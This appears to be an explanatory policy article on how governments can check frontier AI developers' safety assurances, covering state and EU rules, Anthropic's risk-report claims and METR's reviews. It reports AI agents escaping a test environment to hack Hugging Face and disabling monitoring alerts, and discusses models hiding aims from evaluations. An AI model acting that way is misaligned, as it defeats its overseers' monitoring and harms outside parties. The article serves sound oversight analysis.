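# How governments can verify AI developers' safety assurances when they cannot audit them directly

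## What governments are being asked to believe, and what they are allowed to see

An AI safety assurance is a developer's statement to a government or the public that a model, safeguard or practice is safe enough, or that the company will keep it so. Developers are the companies that train advanced AI models, and "frontier" developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are those with models at or near the best current performance. Officials rely on assurances when they decide whether to buy a model, whether to let hospitals and power companies depend on it, and whether to let its developer build the next one without intervening. The company holds most of the evidence that would confirm or refute an assurance.

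An assurance can be anything from a single sentence by a spokesperson to a safety case, which is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Either way, someone has to check it. In an audit, an independent person or body (the auditor) checks the developer's claims and practices against evidence and standards, using information that the public does not have. AI companies and the press often call the auditor an "evaluator". Audits vary considerably in depth, and some auditors assign an assurance level, which indicates how much confidence the audit supports and what the auditor had to take on trust.

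### What an assurance looks like

Some assurances concern the model itself. For example, in August 2024 OpenAI published test results for its model GPT-4o and rated it a low risk for cybersecurity, biological threats and autonomous action, and a medium risk for persuasion. Anyone who wants to check such a rating has to test the model.

Tests of that kind are little help when the claim is about a safeguard, because someone has to attack a safeguard to find out whether it works. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a sealed test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI responded that it was strengthening its safeguards, with more robust controls on its agents (models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves) and "more isolated" places to test them, according to Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered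 the public* (2026).

The same incident led to a dispute about company conduct. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he alleges that the company assured the public it ran such tests under strict controls and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped. No court has yet tested the allegation. Logs, emails and witnesses could settle it by showing what the company knew and did at the time, which even a perfect safety score on today's model would not show.

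Promises about the future are even harder to check. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that six companies agreed in early December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month. When a company makes a promise, a government can inspect little except the people who made it and what they stand to lose by breaking it.

### What stays inside the company

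The Hugging Face attack is a fair example of what outsiders normally miss. OpenAI had not released one of the two models involved, so no customer or academic could have tried it beforehand. The attack came from OpenAI's own research environment, lasted more than two days and involved hundreds of agents, according to the attorney general's office. The office also says that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing and has not answered detailed questions about those incidents, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. Many of the answers would be in an incident log, which belongs to OpenAI.

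In October OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Bonta cites this admission in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). This is a risk of internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it, often before or without public release. Outsiders know about the episode because OpenAI published it, and they have no comparable way to learn of one that a developer keeps to itself.

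Training runs, in which a developer builds a model and shapes its behaviour, are no easier to observe. The experts behind a California policy report complained in 2025 that developers do not always share information about how they acquire data, secure their systems or test before release. *California Needs AI Law to Protect from ‘Irreversible Harms,’ Experts Say* (Jackson, 2025) adds that METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, described having only "limited access" in a 2024 evaluation. So even an invited outsider may see only part of the process. Bonta's suit centres on one of the safety decisions behind the technical record, the company's choice to use an environment he calls "flawed and exploitable" to test models it knew to be dangerous. Finding out who made that choice, what warnings they had and whether anyone objected would require internal messages and minutes.

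### Why officials cannot simply go and look

Governments often have no legal right to see the evidence behind a developer's safety assurances. The US government's testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), works through voluntary agreements. By May 2026 it had them with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, an opinion piece that questions the office's independence from the industry. Legal force does not always produce much information either. Attorney General Bonta's office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in September, and his complaint describes the company's response to his subpoenas as "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI's spokesperson points to a detailed technical report, a separate independent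 report that the company commissioned, and its dealings with the attorney general's office. Both accounts could be accurate, because a company can publish a great deal while still choosing what to publish.

Trade secrecy further limits what outsiders can see. The version of the Illinois audit law that the state senate passed lets a developer redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also lets the developer restrict an auditor's note-taking and require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises. Some of these restrictions are sensible, since a full account of how a company guards its model weights, the numbers that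 make up a trained model, would help a thief. But a reader cannot tell whether a redaction protects a legitimate secret or hides an awkward finding.

Even if AI developers gave governments full access, few governments could staff an audit. Hatheway reports that private owners hold nearly 80 per cent of the world's AI computing power and that nearly 70 per cent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. The science of evaluation is also unsettled. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which is known as evaluation awareness, and its behaviour in the test can then be a poor guide to its behaviour in use.

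For most governments, the developer is also abroad. They can set conditions on products that enter their markets. New York's law, for example, applies to a company headquartered elsewhere if its model operates in the state. But such conditions don't give officials access to a laboratory in another country, and they are least effective for a model that the developer keeps for its own use at home.

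The speed of AI development makes these problems worse, because a company may have trained several models since its last annual audit. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, notes that lawmakers may entrench the wrong policy if they act early but leave the public exposed if they wait. The Illinois text offers one compromise by requiring a developer to publish a new report when it "substantially" modifies a model. The developer's own framework describes how it decides which changes are substantial.

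### What governments could demand in December 2026

| Measure | Status | Does it bind developers? | Who sees what | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Yes | Public: safety frameworks, model reports. State: critical incidents within 15 days, summaries of internal-use risk assessments | Up to $1 million per violation |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed 9 September 2026; state still setting up the scheme | No; they regulate auditors | State: auditors' registrations, annual reports from recognised verifiers | For auditors: removal from the registry, referral to the attorney general |
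| California Executive Order N-9-26 | Signed 18 September 2026; recommendations published in November | No; it directs state agencies | Nothing new from developers | None |
| New York RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | Yes | Public: frameworks, model reports. State: registration, incidents within 72 hours, quarterly internal-use summaries | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | In force from 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 | Yes | Much as in New York, plus an annual audit report with redactions for the public | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
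| EU AI Act, rules on general-purpose models | Duties since August 2025; enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 | Yes | European Commission: documents on demand, and the model itself for evaluation | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU Code of Practice | Published July 2025 | Voluntary; a way to show compliance with the Act | Commission's AI Office: signatories' safety frameworks and model reports | None of its own; the Act's fines stand behind it |
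| US federal testing agreements | Five developers as of May 2026 | No | CAISI: models that developers submit | None |
| White House accord | Signed 29 September 2026; deadlines 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | No | A committee of each company's board: reports from internal teams and outside auditors | None |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Bill in the House; sponsors revising it | Not law | Licensed outside verifiers would review developers; government would receive incident reports | June draft: up to $1 million per violation per day |
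| United Kingdom | No statute on frontier models | No | AI Security Institute: models that developers agree to share | None |

California's SB 53 shows how a duty to report can miss the events that worry people most. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) says the law counts a risk as catastrophic if it involves at least 50 deaths, losses above $1 billion, or a biological or chemical weapon, and sets a high threshold for the incidents developers must report. Governor Gavin Newsom's September order asked experts whether to add loss-of-control incidents such as the Hugging Face attack, according to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*. The Senate-passed Illinois text has a similar gap. It counts loss of control over a model if it causes death, bodily injury, or harm on a catastrophic scale. Without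 such harm, the incident counts only if the model used deception to subvert its developer's controls in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

SB 813 and AB 1405 leave developers free to go without an audit, according to the legal news site Mondaq. From 2029, anyone who sells or conducts AI audits of compliance with state law in California must register, and auditors with proven expertise may apply for a higher status as "independent verification organizations". Paying for an audit under SB 813 brings a developer a modest benefit, because the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case if somebody sues over harm from its model. Newsom's order brought some deadlines forward by about a year. The state must publish criteria for the higher status by 1 May 2027 and complete key work on the registry by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor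 Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*.

The experts' response to the order goes much further. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that they want compulsory independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that they also want a 48-hour limit for reporting incidents and an emergency shutdown power, and suggest that officials rather than the companies assign auditors. Developers would also have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. None of these proposals is law, but legislators can propose bills when they return to Sacramento on 7 December.

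New York will collect more information from developers than California does, and faster. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* lists requirements for registration, quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use, and incident reports within 72 hours, or within 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state is also seeking expertise from a new research centre at Binghamton University, which will evaluate advanced systems and help the state's AI office review the companies' frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

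Illinois is the first US state to require annual audits, but it is unclear how much of the audit reports its officials will see. The Senate-passed text requires the developer to send the state a redacted copy, whereas National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* describes full reports going to the emergency management agency and the attorney general. If the state receives only the redacted copy, its officials will know that an audit took place but will see only what the developer chose not to redact. The auditor, by contrast, has a right to unredacted versions of whatever the developer publishes under the law. Virginia has only ordered a study of how to license auditors, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

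The European Commission has the strongest formal powers. Under the AI Act of 2024, it can demand a developer's documents, evaluate a general-purpose model through its interface or source code, appoint independent experts to do so, and require the developer to restrict or withdraw the model. These powers cover foreign companies that sell into the EU, but they have a large gap. The Act generally excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and the Hugging Face attack began in testing.

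The fines differ as much as the powers do. New York and Illinois class developers with annual revenue above $500 million as large. For a company just above that threshold, a $3 million penalty is 0.6 per cent of revenue. For a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion, it is 0.015 per cent, while the European maximum would be $600 million. A state penalty therefore gives a rich developer little reason to disclose something damaging, though the risk of a lawsuit or scandal may give it more.

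The US government has so far relied on voluntary commitments. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for government scrutiny of frontier models before release, and on 29 September he signed a one-page accord with six companies, an approach he called "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to internal controls, an internal team to monitor those controls, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The reports go to the board committee, and the wording quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* does not provide for any reports to the government.

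The dates were set later, at a meeting on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards in place. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* quotes the White House as saying that each company "will aim" to have the board committee meet by that date too. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. In February, an official could therefore find that the companies had met every deadline and still have no audit to read. Earlier pledges give some reason for caution. FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here* reports that in late 2024, shortly before the change of administration, a reporter asked 16 companies whether they would stand by the voluntary commitments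 they had made to President Biden, and only some explicitly said they would.

Congress may replace developers' promises with legal duties. The FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July 2026 by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would require developers to publish risk plans, report incidents and submit to review by independent verifiers (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for this model, stresses that the government could revoke a verifier's licence if its work fails in practice. An earlier draft specified audits every six months with full access to records, staff and systems (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*).

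As introduced, the bill would also have stopped states from adding their own audit and incident-reporting duties. On 19 November Trahan released an outline that would let stricter state laws stand, but did not release the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A bill that has not passed by early January lapses with the outgoing Congress and must be reintroduced. Democrats won both chambers in November, but Lau, Frame and colleagues write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that it is still unclear what form their AI plans will take.

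### Three questions for the official

Across all these regimes, most of what reaches a government is written by the developer, such as frameworks, summaries of risk assessments and short accounts of incidents. An official who has to act on these documents needs to ask whether the assurance is true on today's evidence, whether the government would learn if it stopped being true, and whether those who gave it will remain able and willing to keep it. The second question matters because a developer can change a model, a safeguard or a test environment within days of giving an assurance. The third depends on the governing arrangement behind the assurance, meaning the people, rules and powers that decide whether a promise holds. Boards, company policies and governments' own willingness to oversee developers can all change before the promise falls due.

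## Turning an assurance into claims that could be shown false

When a developer tells a government that the risk from its models is low, nobody can confirm or refute the statement without knowing which models it covers, which risks, and what "low" means. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, complains that AI companies' claims about the danger of losing control of their models are too imprecise to verify or disprove. An official who receives such a claim can start by rewriting it as a list of statements, each of which some observation could show to be false. The work has five steps:

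1. Write down the exact claim, with its scope and date.
2. Split it into the sub-claims on which it depends.
3. Name the evidence for each sub-claim.
4. Name what would show each sub-claim false.
5. Mark the sub-claims that rest only on the developer's word.

A developer that has written a safety case will have done much of this already, though it has little incentive to do the last two steps.

### How a safety case works

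A safety case consists of a claim, evidence and an argument. The evidence is what the developer can show, such as test results, inspection records or a history of trouble-free use. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, and it is often the weakest part. Suppose an engineer claims that a bridge can carry 40-tonne lorries, and cites a single test in which a 60-tonne load crossed it without damage. Even if the test report is accurate, the claim follows only if one crossing is a fair guide to years of traffic, the steel has not corroded since the test, and two lorries never cross together.

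Britain has required offshore oil platform operators to produce safety cases since the early 1990s, after an inquiry into the 1988 Piper Alpha disaster, which killed 167 people. The operator writes the case because it knows the platform best, and the regulator challenges the case. The same division of labour suits AI, although it lets the developer decide how to frame the question.

Anthropic has published arguments of this kind since October 2025. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), assessed the company's models for misalignment, meaning a tendency to pursue aims the developer did not intend. It rated the risk that misaligned actions would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe as very low, but not fully negligible. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is longer and more formal. It also covers automated AI research and chemical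 and biological weapons, but the misalignment section is the best one to practise on because Anthropic numbers its claims.

### Anthropic's August 2026 report, step by step

Anthropic judged that the risk of a catastrophe through its models' misaligned actions was low as of 15 July 2026, the report's coverage date. Most of the argument concerns Mythos 5 and Model 2, a slightly more capable model that Anthropic used only internally. An official who reads the report in December cannot assume it also covers Claude Opus 5, which came out after the coverage date, or Claude Mythos 5.1.

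The report considers eight "pathways" to catastrophe. For example, a model might sabotage safety research, hide flaws in code, corrupt the training data of later models, copy itself out of the company's control, or undermine decisions inside a major government. The report does not cover ordinary errors, job losses, or many incidents that a government would care about. A model could disable a hospital's computers for a day without making Anthropic's claim false, so a health ministry would need a separate assurance about such outages.

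The risk grade also needs a precise meaning. In the document released with Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic explains that it now rates the risk as low rather than very low, because recent disclosures about models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests have made the company less certain. An official should ask what range of probabilities each grade stands for, because otherwise nobody will be able to tell later whether the grade was wrong.

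Anthropic has itself split its assurance into eight claims, which deal mainly with three kinds of misalignment: misalignment it already knows about; unknown misalignment that is pervasive, appearing across most of what a model does; and unknown misalignment that is context-dependent, appearing only in certain situations. Roughly, the risk from each kind is the chance that it exists, times the harm it would do if nothing stopped it, times the chance that safeguards fail. The claims in the table below are Anthropic's, some of them shortened, and the other two columns show what an official might write beside them.

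| Anthropic's claim | What would show it false | What an outsider takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | A trial in which a model does something harmful and the people looking for it miss it | That the trials were hard enough, above all for Model 2 |
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | A past incident that came close to catastrophe, or signs of a deliberate plan in the records of one | That the company's incident records are complete |
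| 3. Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | The same dangerous aim turning up across unrelated tasks | How Anthropic trained the models, and what its own assessment found |
| 4. Expected harm from unknown severe context-dependent misalignment is low | A topic, user or setting that reliably brings out dangerous behaviour | How widely Anthropic searched |
| 5. Safeguards are likely to stop catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | A staged attempt that gets past the safeguards | Results of the company's tests of its safeguards |
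| 6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to stop catastrophic harm from pervasive misalignment | A staged attempt by a model trained to misbehave everywhere | The same results, and how realistic the staged attempts were |
| 7. Threat modelling is sufficient | A plausible route to catastrophe that the eight pathways leave out | Very little, since anyone can look for a missing route |
| 8. Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low | An insider or intruder planting a flaw that testing misses | Who can interfere with training, and how the company checks them |

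Anthropic gives four reasons for Claim 3. Earlier models, which it trained in similar ways, showed no such misalignment. When it deliberately trained models to misbehave, the results were easy to spot, although it is less confident in this reason since the Hugging Face attack. It thinks its actual training methods were somewhat unlikely to produce the problem. Its assessment of the models also found no sign of it. Anthropic concludes from each reason alone that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and from all four together that it is "very unlikely".

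That increase in confidence is fair if the reasons are independent, but at least two of them are not. The record of earlier models and the assessment of the new ones are evidence of alignment only if a misaligned model would have been detected, which is the subject of Claim 1. By "covert capabilities" Anthropic means a model's ability to deliberately undermine the checks the company uses to evaluate and restrain it. If models had that ability, both reasons would fail.

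Much of the argument therefore treats finding no evidence of a problem as evidence that there is none. This reasoning can be sound, but its strength depends on the search. Suppose an official starts with a 10 per cent suspicion that a model has a hidden dangerous aim, and a search finds nothing. If the search catches such aims nine times out of ten and never raises a false alarm, a clean result is ten times as probable from a model without such an aim as from a model with one. This factor, called the likelihood ratio, cuts the suspicion to about 1 per cent. If the search catches only one dangerous aim in five, the ratio is 1.25 and the suspicion falls only to about 8 per cent. In Claim 1, Anthropic in effect asserts that its searches are good, and the first limitation it lists is that models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.

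Claim 1 also affects more than one term of the multiplication, so an official with time to test only one claim should test this one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance that context-dependent misalignment leads to a serious attempt at harm is 5 per cent, and the chance that safeguards miss the attempt is 10 per cent. The product is 0.5 per cent. If the model can act covertly, both chances rise, perhaps to 20 and 50 per cent, and the product becomes 10 per cent, which is twenty times as high.

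Claim 3 comes next in importance because Claim 6 is modest. Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that safeguards would stop a pervasively misaligned model, so most of the reassurance must come from such a model being improbable. Claim 2 has a more ordinary gap, which is that when Anthropic published the report, it had not yet reviewed the transcripts of an incident involving Mythos 5 during cybersecurity testing by the UK's AI Security Institute. The official can ask whether Anthropic has read them since, and what it found.

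Claim 7 is the easiest to challenge from outside. The October 2025 report listed nine pathways, including one in which a model leaks information to sabotage its own developer. The August list has eight and omits that one. There may be a good reason, such as a judgement that leaks cannot lead to catastrophe by themselves, but an official can notice the change and ask about it without access to the company. The claim numbers have also changed. Claim 1 in Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) concerned prior expectations about the models, so a note that "Claim 1 is sound" is ambiguous without the date of the report.

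### What METR accepted and what it rejected

Some entries in the table's right-hand column become less worrying once an outsider has seen the underlying material. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's arguments five times between October 2025 and November 2026. Each time it agreed that the risk was low or very low but disputed part of the company's case.

The gap between a developer's conclusion and its argument was widest in May 2026, when METR published its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed in February that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model automating research and development. Part of its evidence was an internal survey about how people used the model. METR found the sample too small, the questions too coarse and the framing poor, and noticed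 that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also objected that AI could speed up research considerably, and dangerously, before automating it completely. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests after the model's release and the lack of any public report since then that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field.

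In METR's October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. An official who read only their conclusion might mistake it for an endorsement of Anthropic's survey. Because their agreement rests mainly on the models' limited capabilities, it gives little reassurance about a more capable successor.

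Anthropic used to rely more openly on its models' limited abilities as evidence of safety. One of the three main claims in its 2025 report was that Claude Opus 4 was unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that required it to work alone for more than tens of minutes. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed with that claim. By August 2026, Anthropic had dropped it from the numbered list of claims, and the first question had become whether a model could act unnoticed. Developers can test fairly directly whether a model can finish a task, but it is much harder to show that a capable model is not hiding something.

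The 2025 review is a useful template for an official's own notes because METR graded the reasoning, the information and its own agreement separately for each claim. It agreed that each of the nine pathways contributed little risk, but only "mostly" agreed that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. Anthropic had not made clear how complex a task had to be, and METR suggested measuring complexity by the length of the task. METR also thought the model might act on misaligned aims without spelling them out in its written reasoning. Elsewhere, Anthropic had cited how easily users could trick Opus 4 into breaking its rules as a sign of limited ability. METR replied that this was barely evidence, since a capable model can also be easy to trick.

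By March 2026 the main dispute was about how much Anthropic's tests could detect. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe through misaligned actions by Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. However, it worried that evaluation awareness had weakened the company's alignment assessment, and it knew of minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. Those misses are direct evidence of how well the assessment could detect misbehaviour, so they are more informative than another clean result. METR also said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

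In November METR disputed a different kind of claim. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. A government might well accept that the risk was low and still want to know whether the models had crossed the threshold.

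These reviews rested on different amounts of evidence. In 2025 METR read the unredacted report, a draft review by an internal Anthropic team and sample data from tests, and interviewed key employees. It also asked whether anyone had blown the whistle about the report. It judged Anthropic's redactions to the public version reasonable, but could not publish the company's answers to its checklist of assumptions. In spring 2026 it again saw non-public material, including five passages that METR (2026) describes as missing from the public report on Opus 4.6. The review of 20 October was "relatively lightweight" and relied only on the internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication or redacted any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues say that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions.

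METR saw the private report and extensive other data for the November review, which was part of a longer assessment inside the company. Anthropic could redact anything non-public, but METR could disclose any redactions and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. The companion document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Outsiders can therefore read the conclusions of METR's most in-depth review of the company but can check little of the reasoning behind them.

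### The danger of writing towards a conclusion

The main criticism of safety cases is that they become paperwork to support a decision already made. The best-known example is the safety case for the RAF's Nimrod aircraft. On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared the safety case for the Ministry of Defence, with another defence company, QinetiQ, as independent adviser.

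Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the safety case had been the best opportunity to catch the design flaws that probably caused the fire. These flaws meant that fuel could reach a very hot air duct. But the people involved assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for about 30 years, and they treated the work as a box-ticking exercise. BAE Systems left 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and 30 per cent "unclassified", including the fire hazard, and did not tell its customer how many remained. Ministry staff then graded the fire hazard as tolerable, and QinetiQ supported the result without reading BAE Systems' reports.

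The appeal to 30 years of flying was an argument from absence, based on a much longer record than any AI model has. That record misled people partly because the RAF had changed the aircraft, adding mid-air refuelling to a design that originally lacked it. AI developers change their models far more often, and have at least as strong a commercial reason to reach a favourable conclusion.

One reply to this criticism is to have a reviewer assume that Model 2 is dangerous and good at hiding it, then ask which of Anthropic's observations would have come out differently. Any observation that would have looked the same adds nothing to the safety case. METR made a related request in 2025, when it urged Anthropic to state which pieces of evidence were critical, so that readers would know which results would change the conclusion.

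Independent challenge also helps if the challengers read the material. An earlier version of METR's 2025 review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The final version listed three significant issues and nine minor ones, because Anthropic had dealt with many of the original issues, although METR had also found some new ones. The August 2026 report includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model. That review may well catch errors, but an official should not count it as independent, since the models under examination come from the same company.

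A developer can also state its confidence in each claim and lower it when the evidence changes. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a critical commentary, Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic concedes objections in its August report without changing its conclusions. The complaint has some merit, but Anthropic did raise its overall risk rating from "very low" to "low", which a company writing purely for show would have little reason to do. Incidents in testing prompted that change, though. An official should ask what further incident would move the rating to "moderate", and get the answer in writing before one happens.

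Cotra argues that the science of losing control of AI is too young for anyone to verify tidy claims, and that outside investigators should instead form hypotheses, look for new evidence and publish as much of it as they can. If she is right, an official who follows the five steps will have little or no evidence to list for many claims. Each gap still gives the official something specific to request from the developer. For Claim 1, that would be a trial in which outsiders try to get a model to do harm unnoticed, with a published count of how often they succeed.

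## What a developer's word is worth by itself

Some claims on an official's list will have no support except the developer's word. That word is useful evidence only if a developer with poor practices would have been less likely to give it. Almost any company that wants to sell a model will call it safe, so that statement alone should change an official's mind very little.

### Weighing a statement

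Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how little. It is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an official thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that a developer's safety practices are sound, so the odds are 0.70 / 0.30, or 2.33. A developer with sound practices would give the assurance with probability 0.95, and one with unsound practices would give it with probability 0.85. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.85, or 1.12, so the assurance raises the odds to 2.61 and the official's estimate to about 72 per cent.

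Suppose the official also has the result of an outside test that sound developers pass 90 per cent of the time and unsound ones 20 per cent. A pass has a likelihood ratio of 4.5, which raises the odds that the developer is sound to 11.7 to 1 and the official's belief to about 92 per cent. A fail lowers that belief to about 25 per cent. Either result changes the official's belief by at least 20 points, compared with two points for the assurance.

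The official learns more when a developer declines to give an assurance than when it gives one. Five per cent of sound developers would decline, compared with 15 per cent of unsound ones, so a refusal lowers the official's confidence that the developer is sound from 70 to 44 per cent.

Multiplying the two ratios assumes that, among unsound developers, those that give the assurance are no more likely to pass the test than those that don't, and that the same holds among sound ones. This assumption could easily fail, because the unsound developers most willing to give an assurance may be the ones that have trained their models to do well on the test. If 60 per cent of the unsound developers that give the assurance pass, the test's ratio falls to 1.5 and a pass raises the official's confidence only to 80 per cent. If developers can rerun the test until they pass and publish only that run, every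 developer will report a pass and the official's confidence should stay at 72 per cent.

Repeated assurances also fail to meet this condition. If the same claim comes from a chief executive, a spokesperson and a blog post, an official who counts it three times will wrongly raise their confidence in it from 70 to 77 per cent.

### When talk is free

Economists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that cost nothing to send and that nobody can check. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a well-informed sender and a receiver who has to act on what the sender says. It finds that messages can be more informative when the two sides want more similar things.

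In *Lecture 4* of an MIT course, Wolitzky (2024) works through a simple case that fits an AI developer quite well. Suppose safety runs from 0 to 100, every score is equally likely, and only the developer knows the true one. The official wants an accurate estimate, while the developer wants the estimate to be 10 points too high. Each one's loss grows with the square of the gap between the official's estimate and the one they want. The developer cannot credibly report an exact score, because the official would expect it to exaggerate. The most it can credibly convey is whether the score is above or below 30. The cutoff is 30 because a developer with that score wants an estimate of 40, which is equally far from the estimates that the two messages produce, 15 and 65. If the developer wants to exaggerate by 25 points or more, it cannot credibly convey anything.

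In the extreme case, a developer wants permission to release its model whether or not it is safe, and its assurance gives the official no information. But developers and governments share some interests. Neither wants the model's weights stolen, so a developer's warning that somebody has tried to steal them is more credible than its claim to have excellent security.

Comparisons can also be credible when praise is not. In one of Wolitzky's examples, a seller has two goods and doesn't care which one the buyer takes, so the seller can honestly say which is better. Doing so raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds. An official could similarly ask a developer which of two safeguards it would rather rely on, instead of asking whether both are good. The answer is much less useful if the developer has another reason to favor one of them, for example because it is cheaper to run.

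The cheap-talk model is too pessimistic in one respect, because it assumes that lying carries no penalty. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats lying without penalty and being unable to lie as two ends of a continuum. Most assurances to governments fall between them, because a false statement can lead to a fine or a lawsuit. But the expected penalty for lying depends heavily on the wording. It is close to zero for "our controls are robust", which nobody could prove false, and much higher for a dated statement about a particular test.

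The model is also too optimistic in assuming that the sender knows the truth. A developer can sincerely report that it has found no hidden aims in an AI system and still be wrong, and better incentives for honesty would not help with that.

### Paying to be believed

An act that takes money or effort can persuade people when words alone would not. In Michael Spence's 1973 model, job applicants use education to show employers that they are able. This works only if education takes so much more money or effort for less able applicants that only the able ones find it worthwhile.

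Suppose, again with invented numbers, that official approval is worth $100 million to any developer. An outside attack on its safeguards would cost a sound developer $40 million and an unsound one $130 million, because the unsound one would have to rebuild its safeguards to pass. Only the sound developer volunteers, so volunteering is good evidence that a developer is sound. If the attack costs both $40 million, both volunteer and the official learns nothing, despite the money they spent.

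AI has weakened one signal of this kind. *Three Ceilings* (2026), a paper on markets for expert services, points out that a rigorous legal memorandum used to be harder for an incompetent firm to produce than for a competent one. Generative AI now lets anyone produce a persuasive document with little effort. The same presumably applies to safety cases, whose length and polish once showed at least that somebody had put in the work.

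According to *Three Ceilings*, promises to pay if something goes wrong still work as signals, because a careless firm expects to pay out more often than a careful one. This signal is limited for AI safety because a company cannot pay more than it owns, so in a large enough disaster careful and careless developers would lose the same amount. Some liability insurance policies began excluding generative AI in January 2026, which leaves more of the risk with whoever made the promise. Customers also have to recognize that the model failed. Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, observe that warranties are uncommon for professional services because clients find it hard to judge quality even afterwards. Similarly, a hospital that loses data may never learn that a flaw in a model was the cause.

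Researchers at CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, distinguish four ways in which a signal about AI can be costly:

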